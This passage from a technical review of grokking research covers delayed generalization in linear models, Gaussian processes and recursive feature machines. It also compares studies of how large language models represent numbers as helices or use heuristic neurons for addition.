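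Riemenschneider and Frank confirmed that their networks depended on a few frequencies, but they assumed the networks used the Clock algorithm and did not study the delay between memorization and generalization. Their results support the broader idea behind the 2022 work on parallelograms, that the relations in the training data determine how much structure training favors.

### Grokking without a neural network

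*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* tests whether the delay requires a neural network. Its simplest case is linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The model learned to classify a number x from two training examples, with x, x², x³ and sin(100x) as inputs. Only x was useful, but its weight started at 0.0005, while the other three started at 0.9. The model fitted the two examples early and did well on new ones much later, as weight decay removed the misleading weights.

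The researchers chose these starting weights to produce the delay, so the example shows that grokking is possible in a linear model, not that it is common. Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to known examples, grokked from typical starting values on two classification tasks, one of which had three relevant inputs and 37 irrelevant ones. Neither the linear model nor these Gaussian processes grokked once the researchers removed the penalty on complexity.

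Like the proof that ridge regression can grok, the linear model shows that generalization can come late even when a model learns no new features. The results are consistent with *Omnigrok*'s claim that a pressure towards simplicity can slowly turn a poor fit into a good one, but they give less support to its picture of a shell of good weight norms. In a Gaussian process fitted to a sine wave, the measure of similarity had only two adjustable parameters, so the researchers could map the whole loss surface. The model grokked from one kind of starting point, but the map showed no clear shell.

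None of these non-neural models learned modular addition. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained a non-neural model that did, called a recursive feature machine. It is a kernel machine with an added procedure for learning features. Kernel machines also predict from similarity, but they normally have no way to learn features.

Each pair of numbers enters as a list x of 2p digits, with a 1 marking a, another marking b, and zeros elsewhere. The machine measures the similarity of two inputs with a matrix M, for example as

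K(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²

It then repeats two steps:

1. Solve directly for the predictor f that fits every training example exactly.
2. Measure how strongly f responds to small changes in each input, and build a new matrix from the average over the n training examples:

M_new = [(1/n) Σ J_i J_iᵀ]^(1/2)

J_i lists how fast the outputs change with each input at example i. Directions that strongly affect the answer get more weight in the next round.

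On addition modulo 61, the training loss was zero in every round. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose quickly to 100%. During the rounds in which neither test loss nor test accuracy improved, M steadily developed a striped pattern, in which the entry linking a to b depends only on their difference or sum modulo 61. The pattern also appeared for multiplication and division once the researchers ordered the numbers by discrete logarithm.

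The stripes are closely related to the circles in neural networks, because a matrix with this pattern treats each Fourier wave separately. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable striped matrices computes the same function as a version of the Clock that uses every frequency. The proof assumes a separate matrix for each answer and training on the whole table, whereas the machine in the experiments used one matrix and was trained on only part of the table.

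They also tested whether the pattern causes generalization. An ordinary kernel machine generalized when they transformed its inputs with a random striped matrix. A neural network trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on inputs transformed this way, but had not done so after 3,000 epochs on the usual inputs. Since a random matrix of this form was enough, the kernel machine didn't need to find particular frequencies.

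This strongly supports the MIT group's claim that generalization comes from structured representations. Recursive feature machines learn features, so they contradict only the claim that the learning requires a neural network. They also generalize late without gradient descent or weight decay, which adds to the evidence that grokking does not require a falling weight norm.

However, the experiment can't show what drives the change in a neural network. The machine rebuilds its features in every round even though its loss is already zero, whereas a neural network with zero loss and no weight decay would stop changing.

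### Addition in large language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, along with many other skills. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models, each with six to eight billion weights, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77% and 98% of these sums right. Tegmark also belonged to the MIT group.

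They found that the models represent a number a approximately by nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, and a circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so they call this a generalized helix. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is even. All four circles repeat after 100, so only the linear term, a itself, can distinguish 128 from 28.

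To check that the models use this structure, they ran a model on a different sum, a′ + b, and replaced its internal state for a′ with a helix fitted to a. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of a + b by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real state for a. A fit based on powers of a raised it by only 3.09. The helix therefore preserves most of what GPT-J uses for addition. For three other kinds of problem, including integer division, the helix did worse than principal components, so the models' representation of numbers probably contains further structure.

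Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention copies the two helices to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They conclude that the models use the Clock, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. Any method that gives the answer in the same form as the inputs would produce a helix for a + b, and the Pizza also turns two points on a circle into a third. The evidence for circular representations is therefore good, but the evidence that the models use the Clock is much weaker. It is weaker still for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b had less effect on the answer.

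Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorized sums. Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or an answer between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the logits of the answers that fit. The right answer ends up with the highest logit because many of these neurons raise it.

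| | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B |
| Operations | Mainly addition | Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division |
| Neurons needed | 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80% of prompts | About 1.5% of neurons in each middle and late layer of Llama3-8B recovered most of the correct answer's logit |
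| How well the description fits | Waves in a, b and a + b gave about 75% of the performance of the real neurons | At least one heuristic matched 91% of the most important neurons |

The 75% measures how well a model performs when fitted formulas replace its neurons, while the 91% is the share of neurons whose responses overlap sufficiently with a pattern on a list the researchers drew up. The last row therefore doesn't show that heuristics explain more of the models' behaviour than waves do.

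Nikankin and colleagues got better evidence by switching neurons off. When they switched off the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on sums to which it applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other sums usually fell less. Switching off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a given sum reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number from heuristics that didn't apply.

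The two descriptions overlap considerably. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to a range of answers may follow part of a slow wave with period 100. Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like features matter but consider them only part of the mechanism. In McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, each neuron picks out a set of possible answers and the logits add up the evidence, which would fit a bag of heuristics about as well as a Clock. The descriptions differ on whether the neurons work together to build a representation of the sum or each contribute a separate clue.

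According to a review of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds with learned heuristics and features that work like entries in a lookup table. One such feature responds when the inputs end in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. This resembles the bag of heuristics, but it is also addition on the circle with period 10. Anthropic's method graphs the features that influence an answer. In another case study of the same model, the researchers concede in the Transformer Circuits Thread that an important step went through attention and did not appear in their graph. Such a graph is therefore weak evidence that no multiplication takes place in attention.

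Some language models represent numbers as helices, so circular representations also occur outside modular tasks. The helices have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which match decimal notation, whereas the frequencies in the small networks are arbitrary. None of these studies of trained language models tests the MIT group's explanations of the delay before generalization.

### Whether language models grok during pretraining

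Grokking is hard to define for a language model in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The model may train on most of its text only once, so there may be no period when it has fitted the whole training set but still fails on similar unseen text. Researchers can instead look for delayed generalization on one skill, or for a general mechanism that replaces memorization inside the network.

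Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a replacement in Pythia-6.9B. They examined copies of the model saved during training, taking one every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that would remain to the end already provided an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to correct answers. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the model had relied on another mechanism earlier.

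This counts against a late switch from memorized sums to a general method in this model. It is little evidence of how the model first learned to add, because the earliest copy examined, from step 23,000, was already good at arithmetic. Gradual change inside the network is also compatible with grokking, since in Nanda and colleagues' transformer the Clock grew for thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose.

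The study did not measure the weight norm or track how the helix formed, so it did not test either of the MIT group's explanations of the delay. A direct test would need a record of which sums the training text contained and how often, so that researchers could compare the model's accuracy on those sums with its accuracy on sums absent from the text.
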